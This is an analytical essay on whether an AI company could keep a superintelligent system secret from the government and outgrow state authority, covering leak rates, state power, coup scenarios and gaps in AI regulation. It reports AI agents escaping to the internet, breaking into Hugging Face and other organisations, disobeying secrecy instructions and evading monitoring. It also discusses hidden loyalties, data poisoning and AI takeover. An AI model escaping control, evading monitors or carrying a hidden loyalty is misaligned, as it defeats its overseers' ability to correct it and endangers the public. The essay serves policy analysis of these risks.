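A spy inside the company could learn everything, including what the system is for, and might also steal the weights. Harris and Harris think Chinese intelligence already has this kind of access, and Kokotajlo expects Chinese spies to find out about any secret project.

If a foreign government discovered the project, that would not necessarily help the American public. Announcing the discovery would expose the government's source and give up an advantage, so it would more likely keep quiet and speed up its own work, as the Soviet Union did after it learned of the Manhattan Project. Because American agencies spy on China but not on American companies, the US government might first learn of an American company's project by intercepting a Chinese report about it.

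### How often people leak

Employees are the most likely source for anyone who wants to know what a hidden system can do. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a simple model of how long a group can keep a secret. He wanted to show that vast conspiracies, such as a faked moon landing, would soon fall apart, but the arithmetic works for any secret:

*L* = 1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

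*N* is the number of people who know the secret, and *p* is the chance that a particular one of them exposes it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. *φ* is the chance that at least one of them exposes it in a year. Grimes treats *φ* as a constant yearly rate, so *L* is the chance that the secret is out after *t* years.

Grimes estimated *p*, the chance per person per year of a leak, from three secrets that came out. He assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. The National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme lasted about six years before Edward Snowden exposed it. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 of the agency's staff knew about it, which gives a rate of about 4 in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated, gives almost the same rate. The FBI's use of unsound forensic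 methods involved about 500 people and also lasted six years, which gives a rate of about 245 in a million.

The table applies the formula to a secret kept for one year. The third rate is a rough one based on the Axios report.

| Chance of a leak per person per year | 50 insiders | 500 insiders | 5,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0004% (PRISM) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.0245% (FBI) | 1.2% | 11% | 51% |
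| 0.2% (Axios, illustrative) | 9% | 47% | 63% |

Five thousand people is roughly Anthropic's entire staff, judging by the revenue per employee that Mint reports. Five hundred might be the researchers with access to the best model, and 50 might be a closed team around the chief executive.

At the lowest leak rate, almost any company could keep almost any secret, but Grimes chose that rate to favor the conspirators as much as possible. He assumed that 30,000 people knew about PRISM, and the true number must have been far lower. If it was 300, the rate was a hundred times higher. He also used only secrets that came out, because nobody can count the ones that lasted, and this biases his estimate of the rate upward.

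Mills spoke to more than two dozen people for a single article. Suppose 20 of them were employees, out of 10,000 people at the two companies who knew enough to be worth talking to. That is 0.2%, which is eight times Grimes's highest rate and nearly 500 times his lowest. At that rate, 5,000 insiders would produce an average of ten leaks a year, and the secret would almost certainly come out. The table shows only 63% because *φ* cannot rise above 1, which limits the formula's result for one year to 63% however many people know. The formula is therefore a poor guide for large groups.

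The 0.2% is easy to read too much into. Some of Mills's sources worked outside the two companies. Grimes also assumes that people act independently, but sources often introduce a reporter to their friends. Mills's sources were also describing a debate about models whose existence was already public. Someone who would complain to a journalist about that might still keep quiet about a project the company had ordered them to hide.

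Even so, AI companies probably leak much more than the organisations Grimes studied. Snowden faced criminal charges, while an AI researcher who talks mostly risks losing a job and some shares, whatever protection the law gives. More importantly, some of these researchers think their work could kill everyone, which is a stronger motive than most whistleblowers have had. In February 2026 several experts at the leading companies quit in protest or went public with their fears, according to an Axios newsletter (2026). Grimes's later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, makes explicit that the chance of a leak stays the same however long the secret has lasted. In a project approaching superintelligence, that chance would more likely rise as the staff saw what they were building.

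Money pulls in the other direction. An employee whose shares are worth millions has a good reason to wait, particularly just before a listing.

### What changes when AI agents do the work

All this assumes the company needs hundreds or thousands of people. If AI agents did most of the research, 50 people might be enough, and at the Axios rate the chance of exposure over six months would be about 5%. The company could also lower that rate by choosing people for loyalty, dividing the work so that few of them saw all of it, and using AI to search staff messages for signs of a leak.

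A company can keep a secret more easily with AI agents than with human employees, because agents can't meet with reporters and the company can record everything they write and erase their memories. But agents don't always follow instructions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that was told to keep its test results private. It found a way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site where programmers share code.

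Grimes's formula doesn't work well for AI agents, because copies of one model aren't independent in the way that people are. It would give the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in *AI 2027* a 43% chance of exposing the project within a year, even at his lowest rate. But if a situation leads one copy to leak, it will probably lead many to do so, and otherwise perhaps none will. A company could test in advance whether copies would leak, which it can't do with its staff.

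Even if the team were small, researchers whom the company had moved to other projects would notice that their share of the computing had shrunk and that a few senior people no longer talked about their work. A determined journalist could start with what these researchers had noticed. Grimes leaves out this kind of discovery by people who were never told the secret.

People would also have to believe the leak. On social media, "The intelligence explosion has started" would look like more AI hype, especially from an anonymous account. Logs of the system at work, internal messages or an original discovery would be much more persuasive, but also much riskier to take. Readers could not check the Axios article themselves, even though it had more than two dozen sources.

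### How quickly the incidents of 2026 came out

A hidden system's actions outside the company might also reveal it. The best-documented example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The dates below come from OpenAI's account, as summarised in Willison's (2026) *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and from Reuters reporting relayed in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*.

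| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 May | OpenAI starts training an experimental, unreleased model |
| 26 May | Its agents get indirect access to the internet for the first time |
| 4 July | Agents overload an internal system and cause an outage |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has attacked it |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI staff find evidence of the escape in their logs |
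| About 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face first discuss the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the break-in, five days after it began. It could tell that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not say whose agent it was in its announcement. OpenAI identified whose it was a week or more after the attack started, and the public found out on the tenth day.

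The accounts differ on how OpenAI worked it out. Reuters' sources said that the company realised only after reading Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI said that it was already investigating when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the attackers had used them. OpenAI also said that the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them. In both accounts, the decisive evidence was in OpenAI's own records, which no outsider could have searched.

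Ten days is fast, but it covers only the last and most visible part of the events. Agents first reached the internet eight weeks before OpenAI's announcement, and the public heard nothing about it in that time.

The accident revealed a hidden model. OpenAI's announcement mentioned "an even more capable pre-release model" alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, and its later technical report said that an internal-only research model had done much of the damage. A company protecting a secret project could have said nothing, but it would have risked Hugging Face or the police tracing the attack. OpenAI had told the FBI before it contacted Hugging Face.

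Disclosure took longer when there was no angry victim. OpenAI described the GitHub episode on 20 July, at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer. The company had publicised the same model's mathematical ability two months earlier without mentioning any misbehaviour. Although the results were on a public website, nobody publicly described the incident until OpenAI did. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April, so the public may have waited three months to hear about the earliest break-in.

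Congress was even slower to get details. On 10 August, weeks after the incidents became public, House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters with a total of 51 signatures, asking how the agents had escaped and how OpenAI had monitored its agents during the tests. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies had been reluctant to volunteer such information.

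These cases probably make discovery look easier than it would be for a secret project. A hacked company knows something has happened and wants to know who did it. If a hidden system spent the same week designing its successor, no victim would complain. A careful company could also postpone the deliberate uses that outsiders could notice, such as a run of brilliant trades or a series of unexplained discoveries.

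The company could not rely on the system to keep the project secret. GPT-6 Astra is better than earlier models at avoiding monitoring, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). A more capable successor might act outside the company without its staff noticing, as OpenAI's agents did, and expose the project even if every person involved had kept it secret.

### How long companies have held models back

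Companies usually choose when the public hears about a model. OpenAI kept GPT-4 private for six months, which is in the middle of Kokotajlo's range of three to nine months. The delays visible in 2026 are shorter, but they start at the first public sign of a model rather than at the end of its training, so the real delays were longer.

By 1 August, OpenAI was crediting an internal version of Astra with advances on ten open problems in mathematics. Altman had also been previewing the model's abilities at the White House, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). OpenAI began releasing Astra to customers on 3 September. Five days later, it revealed that an unreleased model more powerful than Astra had produced its proof about the equations of fluid flow, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

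With Mythos, by contrast, the public knew from 7 April that the model existed and roughly why Anthropic was worried about it, but almost nobody could try it. The next day, Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model. News about unreleased models evidently spreads easily when a company has no strong reason to stop it.

A company's silence is harder to interpret. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #162* that OpenAI kept showing off its unreleased model's mathematics and that Anthropic had so far chosen not to take part. He added that mathematics tended to be a relative weakness of Anthropic's, a fair inference at the time. In November an unreleased Claude produced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders who ranked companies by what they displayed would have ranked them inaccurately.

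### What could stay secret longest

If a company let thousands of its staff use a superintelligence, news of it would probably get out within weeks or a few months. It could plausibly stay hidden for a year if only 50 people knew. The 9% in the table understates the overall risk of discovery because it ignores curious colleagues, spies and accidents, but these would have to raise the risk several times over to make discovery within the year likely.

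The company might be able to hide the system's capabilities a little longer than its existence. A rough description could leak with the first news of the model, as it did in the Axios article, but such a description could fit anything from a very good mathematician to a system that outperforms everyone at everything. Based on past delays, a reasonable guess is that outsiders would lack convincing evidence for three to nine months. Embedded evaluators could shorten that considerably if the company showed them the right model.

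How a company uses its system could stay hidden longest, perhaps for more than a year. Power readings, chip contracts and accounts give little evidence of it, and many employees who know about a model would not know what the chief executive asks it to do. Only a few insiders, a well-placed spy or a serious accident would be likely to reveal that a company was using its system to plan a political campaign or to build a successor that obeyed one person.

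These periods are short by the standards of most government secrets, but not compared with an intelligence explosion that takes a few months. The company might not need to hide the model completely. By late 2026 people had become used to hearing that OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models in-house. If one of those models turned out to be a superintelligence, the company could truthfully say it was testing an unreleased model, and few people would find that unusual.

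## Could a company become stronger than the state?

If a state learned of a company's superintelligence only after several months, it might no longer be able to enforce its laws against the company. State authority rests on force, money, information, expertise, legal command and public consent, and a company could surpass the state in one of these while remaining far behind in the others.

### Force

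A company has no army, so the first force it could use is a cyberattack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well models can carry out such attacks with *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to take over. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

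AISI soon got a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and took over a harder range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. No model had taken over Cooling Tower before. Anthropic had not released a new model between the two tests, so an official who relied on the first would have underestimated the company within weeks.

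These ranges are easier than real targets. The model starts with access to a network that nobody is defending, and it faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack a well-defended system, and a military network ought to be well defended.

Even a successful cyberattack doesn't replace a government. In 2022 the criminal group Conti crippled Costa Rica's tax and customs systems, and the president declared a national emergency, but he went on governing. A superintelligence could attack far more systems at once and might design new weapons. But to build those weapons, the company would need factories and materials in places that soldiers can enter. The company's advantage would be greatest in the first hours, if it could stop the government from organising a response.

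### Money

The American government is still far richer than any AI company. In the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, it collected $4.8 trillion and spent $6.8 trillion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It spent about $20 billion a day, so the $131 billion Anthropic held before its listing would have covered less than a week of government spending.

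Revenue is the fairer comparison, because it continues from year to year. The government collected $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025, or about 17% of the economy based on figures in American Action Forum's *CBO*. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue, about 1% of that amount, would overtake the government in under five years if its revenue tripled annually, as the leading companies' revenue roughly has. But customers would then have to spend the equivalent of a sixth of the country's output on its products, and the government could tax the company long before then.

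However, a company could influence a government without matching its budget. Most federal spending goes to commitments such as pensions, health care and interest, while a chief executive has more freedom over how to spend a company's money. Campaigns for the 2024 federal elections cost about $16 billion in total. A company with a hidden system that made money in financial markets could spend several times that on politics.

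### Information and expertise

AI companies can learn about people from their questions to chatbots, much as governments do from tax returns, police records and spies. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and some of them discuss politics. A hidden system could search those conversations for an official's debts or a journalist's sources. Privacy law and contracts forbid some of this. The state can also demand the company's records with a warrant, while the company can't force anyone to talk to it. That limit on the company would matter less if its system could break into other networks.

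The companies already lead in expertise about AI, and Chesterman writes that they increasingly control the technical knowledge that effective governance depends on. AISI shows that a state can hire people who understand frontier models, but it could test the stronger version of Mythos Preview only because it got access. A government could fall further behind without noticing if its officials used a company's public models to help write rules for the hidden ones.

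### Public consent

A state also needs most people to accept its right to rule. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with nearly 19,000 conversations, that tested how well AI can change minds.

In the first experiment, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points more than the control chat did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters had chosen the topics and researched them for about eight hours. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared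 with 24% to 34% after talking to people.

Hackenburg and colleagues then gave the debaters a tool for practising against the AI that had beaten them, but the debaters still lost by 4.1 points. The AI's advantage disappeared when it had to write at human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. AI seems to win mainly by supplying more information, which doesn't require a superhuman understanding of people.

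In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children, so it can affect what people do as well as what they say. A company could also run millions of these conversations at once, which no campaign could do with human staff.

The study doesn't show that a company could win public consent to rule. Participants heard one side of a single issue, but in politics opponents answer back and can use AI too. Nearly all the AI systems tested were ordinary commercial models, so a company with a secret system wouldn't be the only one with this advantage. If its system were more persuasive, the company would more plausibly use it to defeat a bill or elect a friendly senator than to ask voters to accept the company as their government.

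### What the company still needs from the state

A company that ignored the law would still need physical things, money and people that the state can reach.

| What the company needs | What the state can do | What could weaken the state's hold |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre sites | Send in police or soldiers | Copies of the system abroad |
| Electricity | Order the supplier to cut it off | Generators on site, which still need fuel |
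| Chips | Block new deliveries | Existing chips, which keep working for years |
| Contracts and bank accounts | Freeze money through the courts | Assets held in other countries |
| Staff | Prosecute them, or bar foreign citizens from the work | AI agents that replace them |

A company that moved abroad would mostly replace one state's control with another's. It could send a copy of its system to another country in hours, but the copy would be useless without a large data centre, and the new host country could make its own demands.

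The state's control over companies also depends on who is in office. Chesterman notes that in January 2025 the Biden administration extended export controls from chips to the weights of some advanced models. The Trump administration declined to enforce the new rule and moved to rescind it, though it kept controls on chips.

These needs also give the government bargaining power. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies could tell officials about their internal systems in return for access to energy and better protection against theft. A company would find this deal attractive while still building data centres, but less so once it had all the power and chips it needed.

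### The release restrictions of June 2026

The power to give legally binding orders is the hardest part of state authority for a company to imitate. The American government tested this power on the two leading AI companies in June 2026, when one department wanted fewer people to have access to their models. Earlier that year, another department, the Pentagon, had tried to make Anthropic loosen its limits on Claude.

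Anthropic had just released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a limited group. The American government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The letter didn't explain the danger. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood that officials had heard of a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same.

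To ensure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including American ones. It said hundreds of millions of people had access to the model it was recalling. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

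Anthropic obeyed but objected publicly. It thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in a statute. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risks beyond those other public models already posed.

OpenAI gave way without a similar order. Sam Altman spoke to Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, on 24 June. Two days later OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. There were about 20 of them (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that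 political appointees were choosing the customers with "No law. No process. No oversight."

Hours after OpenAI's announcement, the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work on the government's concerns had brought "significant progress". On 30 June his department lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

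No company was close to being able to defy Washington in June 2026. The companies yielded before the government did, and they gave up more. Anthropic shut down its best products the day the letter arrived, although it considered the evidence weak, and OpenAI let officials choose its customers. The government relented after 18 days, when it could say that Anthropic had addressed its concerns.

The government would find it much harder to act against a secret project. Officials acted against Fable because Anthropic had let them test it and then put it on sale. Their order also let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models. A similar order against a hidden system would only stop the company's foreign researchers from using it. That would hurt the company while people did most of the research, but it would matter little once AI agents did.

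### How AI could help a few people seize power

A few people at the top of either the company or the state could also use AI against everyone else. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI could make such refusals matter less in three ways.

A leader could replace people with AI agents that obey only him. At a company, the chief executive might have agents do the research, guard the computers and watch the remaining staff, so he could carry out an illegal plan without any engineer's agreement. A president could do the same with drones and automated government offices, if their instructions put his orders above the law. Both already lead a hierarchy and have a say in what replaces the people below them.

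An AI system could also have a *hidden loyalty*, meaning that someone has secretly trained it to serve one person while it appears to serve its users. It might pass every test and wait for the right moment to act. If it helped build its successors, it could give them the same loyalty, so a single change could spread to every model the company made. Armies and ministries that bought those models would depend on systems that secretly served someone else.

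Company insiders are in the best position to make an AI system secretly serve one person, because they control its training. A head of state could order this in a classified government project or pressure a company to do it. AISI says its research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that *data poisoning* (planting harmful examples in a model's training data) may be easier than people had believed. But planting a simple trigger is still a long way from making a system pursue one person's interests for months without being detected.

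Finally, a small group could have *exclusive access* to the best systems. If only the chief executive's team can use a model that plans strategy or finds software flaws better than any human, nobody else can prepare a defence. A president could get the same advantage by classifying a system or deciding who may buy it. The list of approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol was a mild, temporary form of this power. There is no sign that the administration meant to use it for a coup, but a less scrupulous administration could reserve a strong model for its allies.

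These methods work best together. A company head with exclusive access could put a hidden loyalty into the systems the army buys, then use those systems to seize power, using a crisis as an excuse. A president could move more slowly, using loyal AI to find opponents, manage the press and win elections that were no longer fair, without ordering troops into the streets. Stix and colleagues likewise warn that power built up unnoticed inside a company could disrupt democracy either gradually or abruptly.

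### Whether such a coup could succeed

A coup by a company alone is unlikely in the next few years because soldiers and police are still overwhelmingly human and armies are slow to change equipment. But plotters have rarely needed to defeat a whole army. They have seized a few key places and convinced everyone else that resistance was pointless. AI that could cut communications and imitate a general's voice would help them do that, even without robots.

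Other people with good AI could also fight back. AISI found that leading *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, were about four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyberattacks. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If that continued, a lead would soon disappear, although a coup might take only days. AISI also warns that the result doesn't show whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it could compare only models it knew about. If the length of tasks AI can complete normally doubles every four months, six months of secret work at twice that pace would produce a model that could handle tasks about eight times as long as the public one could.

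The AI might not obey the plotters either, so a sensible plotter would hesitate to trust it with an army. AISI reports that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned *supply-chain attacks* (tampering with software that the victim later installs) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In an incident during AISI's own cyber testing, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

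The possibility that the AI has goals of its own is a good reason not to attempt a coup, but it doesn't make an attempt any safer for the rest of the world. To succeed, the plotters would have to give the AI wide powers and remove the people who could stop it. If the AI did have its own goals, those steps would make it much easier for the AI to take over, and it could do so even if the plotters failed.

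Hidden loyalties are probably the most serious of these dangers at a private company, because a few engineers could change a model's training without anyone else knowing. Replacing an army's soldiers with machines would take years and happen in view of Congress, so legislators would have time to object.

### The English East India Company

The English East India Company is the best historical example of a company with the powers of a state. Elizabeth I chartered it in 1600 and gave it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters allowed it to make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. It raised small forces to guard its trading posts, then larger ones in the 1740s and 1750s to fight the French and their Indian allies.

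In 1757 about 3,000 East India Company troops under Robert Clive beat the much larger army of the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had conspired with one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, who held back his men and got the throne in return. In 1765, after another victory, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam II granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax. By about 1803 the company had around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

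Parliament recovered control of the East India Company in stages, starting when the company ran short of money and asked the government for help in 1772. The next year Parliament lent it £1.4 million and passed the Regulating Act, which required the company to show ministers its letters about revenue and war. Parliament also named a governor-general and a council to run Bengal, and provided for a royal court in Calcutta.

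These controls were weak, and the company fought stronger ones. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to transfer the company's government of India to commissioners named by Parliament. The company campaigned against it, and King George III let the lords know he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, and the king dismissed the ministry.

William Pitt's India Act of 1784 let the East India Company keep its trade and its control over most appointments, but created a Board of Control that could read the company's dispatches and change its political and military orders. Parliament ended most of the company's trading monopoly in 1813 and the rest in 1833. In 1857, many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled. The following year, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown, 93 years after the company had won the right to tax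 Bengal.

Parliament had advantages that would also help a modern government. The company's directors, shareholders and bank accounts were in London. It needed Parliament to renew its privileges and often needed the Royal Navy to protect it. Its army was half a year's voyage away and couldn't threaten Westminster. The company's friends in Parliament helped to delay reform but didn't prevent it.

The comparison is too reassuring in other ways. Britain knew that the company was conquering India and celebrated its victories, so Parliament never had to uncover a secret. Parliament passed its first serious law eight years after the company was granted the taxes, and an intelligence explosion might allow far less time. Ministers could intervene because the company needed a loan, which the owner of a superintelligence might never need. The company's soldiers had grievances that could lead them to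 rebel, but AI systems with a hidden loyalty might not rebel.

The East India Company overpowered Indian states at a time when the Mughal empire was already breaking up, but it never overpowered the British state. Similarly, an American AI company would find it much easier to dominate a small country with poor cyber defences than to dominate the United States.

### Overpowering a state and making it dependent

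A company overpowers a state when it can defeat or ignore an attempt to enforce the law against it. It makes a state dependent when officials could still enforce the law, but the country would lose something it needs if they did.

Shah Alam's agreement with the East India Company shows how the second can lead to the first. The company left him as emperor, promised him an annual payment, and collected taxes in his name. A few years later it stopped paying, and he had no officials or army in Bengal to force it to pay.

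A modern government could come to depend on an AI company without anyone planning it. Suppose the tax office, the air force and most hospitals run on one company's models. If the company broke the law, suspending its licence would stop tax refunds and cancel surgeries, so the regulator would probably choose a fine instead. Chesterman points out that large parts of the economy already depend on AI companies' success, so a government might also spare a company to avoid a market crash.

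A hint of this appeared in June 2026, when the government began to lift its restrictions. It first restored Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, because cyber defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. Officials evidently saw harm in withholding it from them. That harm was tolerable after two weeks, but it might not be if every competent defender relied on a single company's system.

A company could create this kind of dependence while keeping its superintelligence secret, by selling what the system produced, such as software repairs, drug designs or narrower models. The government would know these products well without knowing that it depended on a superintelligence. It could protect itself by keeping a second supplier and enough experts of its own to manage without the first, though the money spent on both would look wasted until there was a dispute.

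The United States is much more likely to become dependent on a company than to be defeated by one, unless someone inside the government helps the company. Other countries have less protection against either outcome. On 12 June, foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 because of a dispute between an American company and a US government department. They had no vote in Washington and no alternative version of the model to switch to.

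## Does the law reach a system that is never released?

The American government can still stop an AI company if it knows what the company has built. But most AI rules require a company to report on a model only when it releases the model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that also cover internal use. If a company obeyed them, state officials would probably receive some information about a hidden superintelligence within about three months, though it might be only a short, confidential summary that nobody outside the company had checked.

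### Why release is the usual trigger

Regulators usually check a product when it goes on sale, because before then it can hardly hurt anyone outside the factory. A release also has a date that a court can establish, and it produces evidence that the seller doesn't control, because users complain, researchers run tests, and competitors look for faults. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find that the AI rules of 2025 rest on the same assumptions. The rules treat development as a stage that ends before deployment begins, and outside users as the main source of risk.

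Neither assumption holds for a frontier model in internal use. Staff may run a version without the usual refusals and let it change the company's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. There may also be no point when anyone decides to deploy it, because a model can begin as an experiment and become something the company relies on.

Some industries have rules that apply well before a product is released. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear power plants, and drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their plans before they test a new drug on people. A reactor can melt down and a drug trial can kill volunteers whether or not a product is ever released. After OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, it is hard to argue that frontier AI should be regulated like ordinary products.

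### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the European Union's rules, the California and New York laws, and a bill in Congress. They found three gaps in all of them.

Companies can dispute whether the rules apply. California and New York expect a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively internally", but neither state defines "extensively". A company might claim that use by 50 people isn't extensive, even if those 50 people direct 100,000 agents.

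The rules also rely on checks at particular times, while internal models change constantly. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it a little more every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable. If each change is too small to matter under the company's own criteria, the company does not have to make a new disclosure.

The most serious gap is that regulators don't know what to ask for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but officials would first have to know that the developer had a system worth examining.

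Kwon and Casper suggest that duties could depend on what a system does, such as whether it performs important work that the company relies on. This would target the right systems, but regulators would have to trust the company's description of the work. A threshold for the total computing used to run a model would be easier to verify, though it could include a harmless model that is used heavily and miss a dangerous one that ran briefly.

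### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, about five times as many as GPT-4 needed. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to an outside party, so it never has to publish one for a model it keeps to itself.

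Other parts of SB 53 do apply to internal use. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model used internally evades oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

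The duty is weaker than it sounds. The office receives a summary, not the test results. If the company has assessed nothing since its last report, it may have nothing to send, though it can't put off assessments for long without breaking its own framework. The summary also covers risk rather than capability, so a company that sincerely believed its superintelligence was well contained could report a low risk without explaining what the system could do.

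The law also defines *catastrophic risk* narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons, a model's unsupervised crimes or cyberattacks, or its escape from control. A chief executive's use of a superintelligence to plan a political campaign would fall outside this definition.

Companies must report a *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The theft of a model's weights counts only if someone is hurt as a result, so spies could steal a superintelligence without triggering a report. The most useful clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. It applies even if nobody is hurt, but only if the company notices the deception, the deception materially increases catastrophic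 risk, and it happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

California exempts the internal-use summaries from its public records law. Officials may pass incident reports and employees' warnings to the Legislature, the governor or the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. Kwon and Casper describe the power more broadly, but under the law's wording, an official who read an alarming summary would have no clear authority to warn legislators. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made internal risk assessments public and allowed penalties of up to $10 million. Lawmakers reduced the maximum to $1 million per violation, about a millionth of Anthropic's value when it listed its shares.

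New York largely copied California. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter in several ways. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and they need the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. The regulator, an office in the Department of Financial Services, may share the internal-use summaries with other government bodies. A large developer also can't develop or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but it doesn't have to list its models. The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in the state, so a company could avoid it by keeping a secret project out of New York.

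Illinois's governor signed the state's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. It requires quarterly summaries and incident reports within 72 hours, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois is also the only one of the three states to require an annual independent audit, starting in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The audit requirement partly closes the gap in verification, but auditors check whether a company follows its framework, and they might not discover a model that managers had left out of the records.

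Better algorithms could also bring a system below the training threshold, as they could under the draft treaty. At the usual pace of improvement, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 10^25 in two years. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, but a company could move faster than the Legislature.

### Europe and the federal government

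The EU's AI Act probably covers some internal use, because it applies when a company puts a system into service in the EU "for own use". Kwon and Casper think the Act's exemption for scientific research would not protect a company that used AI to develop commercial products. The Act is less clear about the underlying general-purpose models. Its main text refers to placing them on the market, but an explanatory passage counts a model as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. If an American company ran a model on American servers for its American staff, the Act might not apply at all.

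Where the Act does apply, the provider of a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing 10^25 operations in training. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, far more than an American state could impose for one violation.

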